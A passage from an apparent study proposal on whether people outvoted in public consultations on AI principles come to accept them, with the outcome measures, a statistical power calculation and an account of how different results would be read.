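- the result and a specific reply to the main objections, including any changes they led to

All three would have to be true, so the organizers would need to consider the objections before sending any of them.

The main measure would be how willing losers are to accept and comply with the principle. Separate questions would cover perceived fairness and trust in the developer. To measure behavior as well, researchers could let participants give up a small part of their payment to switch off the principle they opposed.

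Such a study would have to be large. The number of losers needed in each arm, meaning each group that the researchers compare, is approximately:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

Here *d* is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The value 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. Detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, which is realistic given the Swedish results, would require about 1,570 losers per arm. Three accounts would require about 4,710 losers, and somewhat more if the researchers adjust for multiple comparisons. The researchers can use the same people to compare the two counting rules, since each rule would have about 2,355 of them.

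The study needs about 11,800 people if 40% of participants lose on a principle, and about 31,400 if the organizers choose only principles that 85% support. A process designed to find consensus is therefore poorly suited to studying people who lose. If 15% of 1,000 participants lose, a comparison of two accounts would have 75 losers in each group and could reliably detect only effects of about 0.46 standard deviations or more.

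The general assurance tests MacCoun's concern most directly. If it raises acceptance as much as the specific reply does, a company has little incentive to answer objections, which is harder. If only the specific reply raises acceptance, honest consultation has a benefit that a company can't easily get from a vague promise. If both raise trust in the developer but losers switch off the principle as often as before, a company could improve its reputation by consulting the public without making its rules any more acceptable to the people who opposed them.
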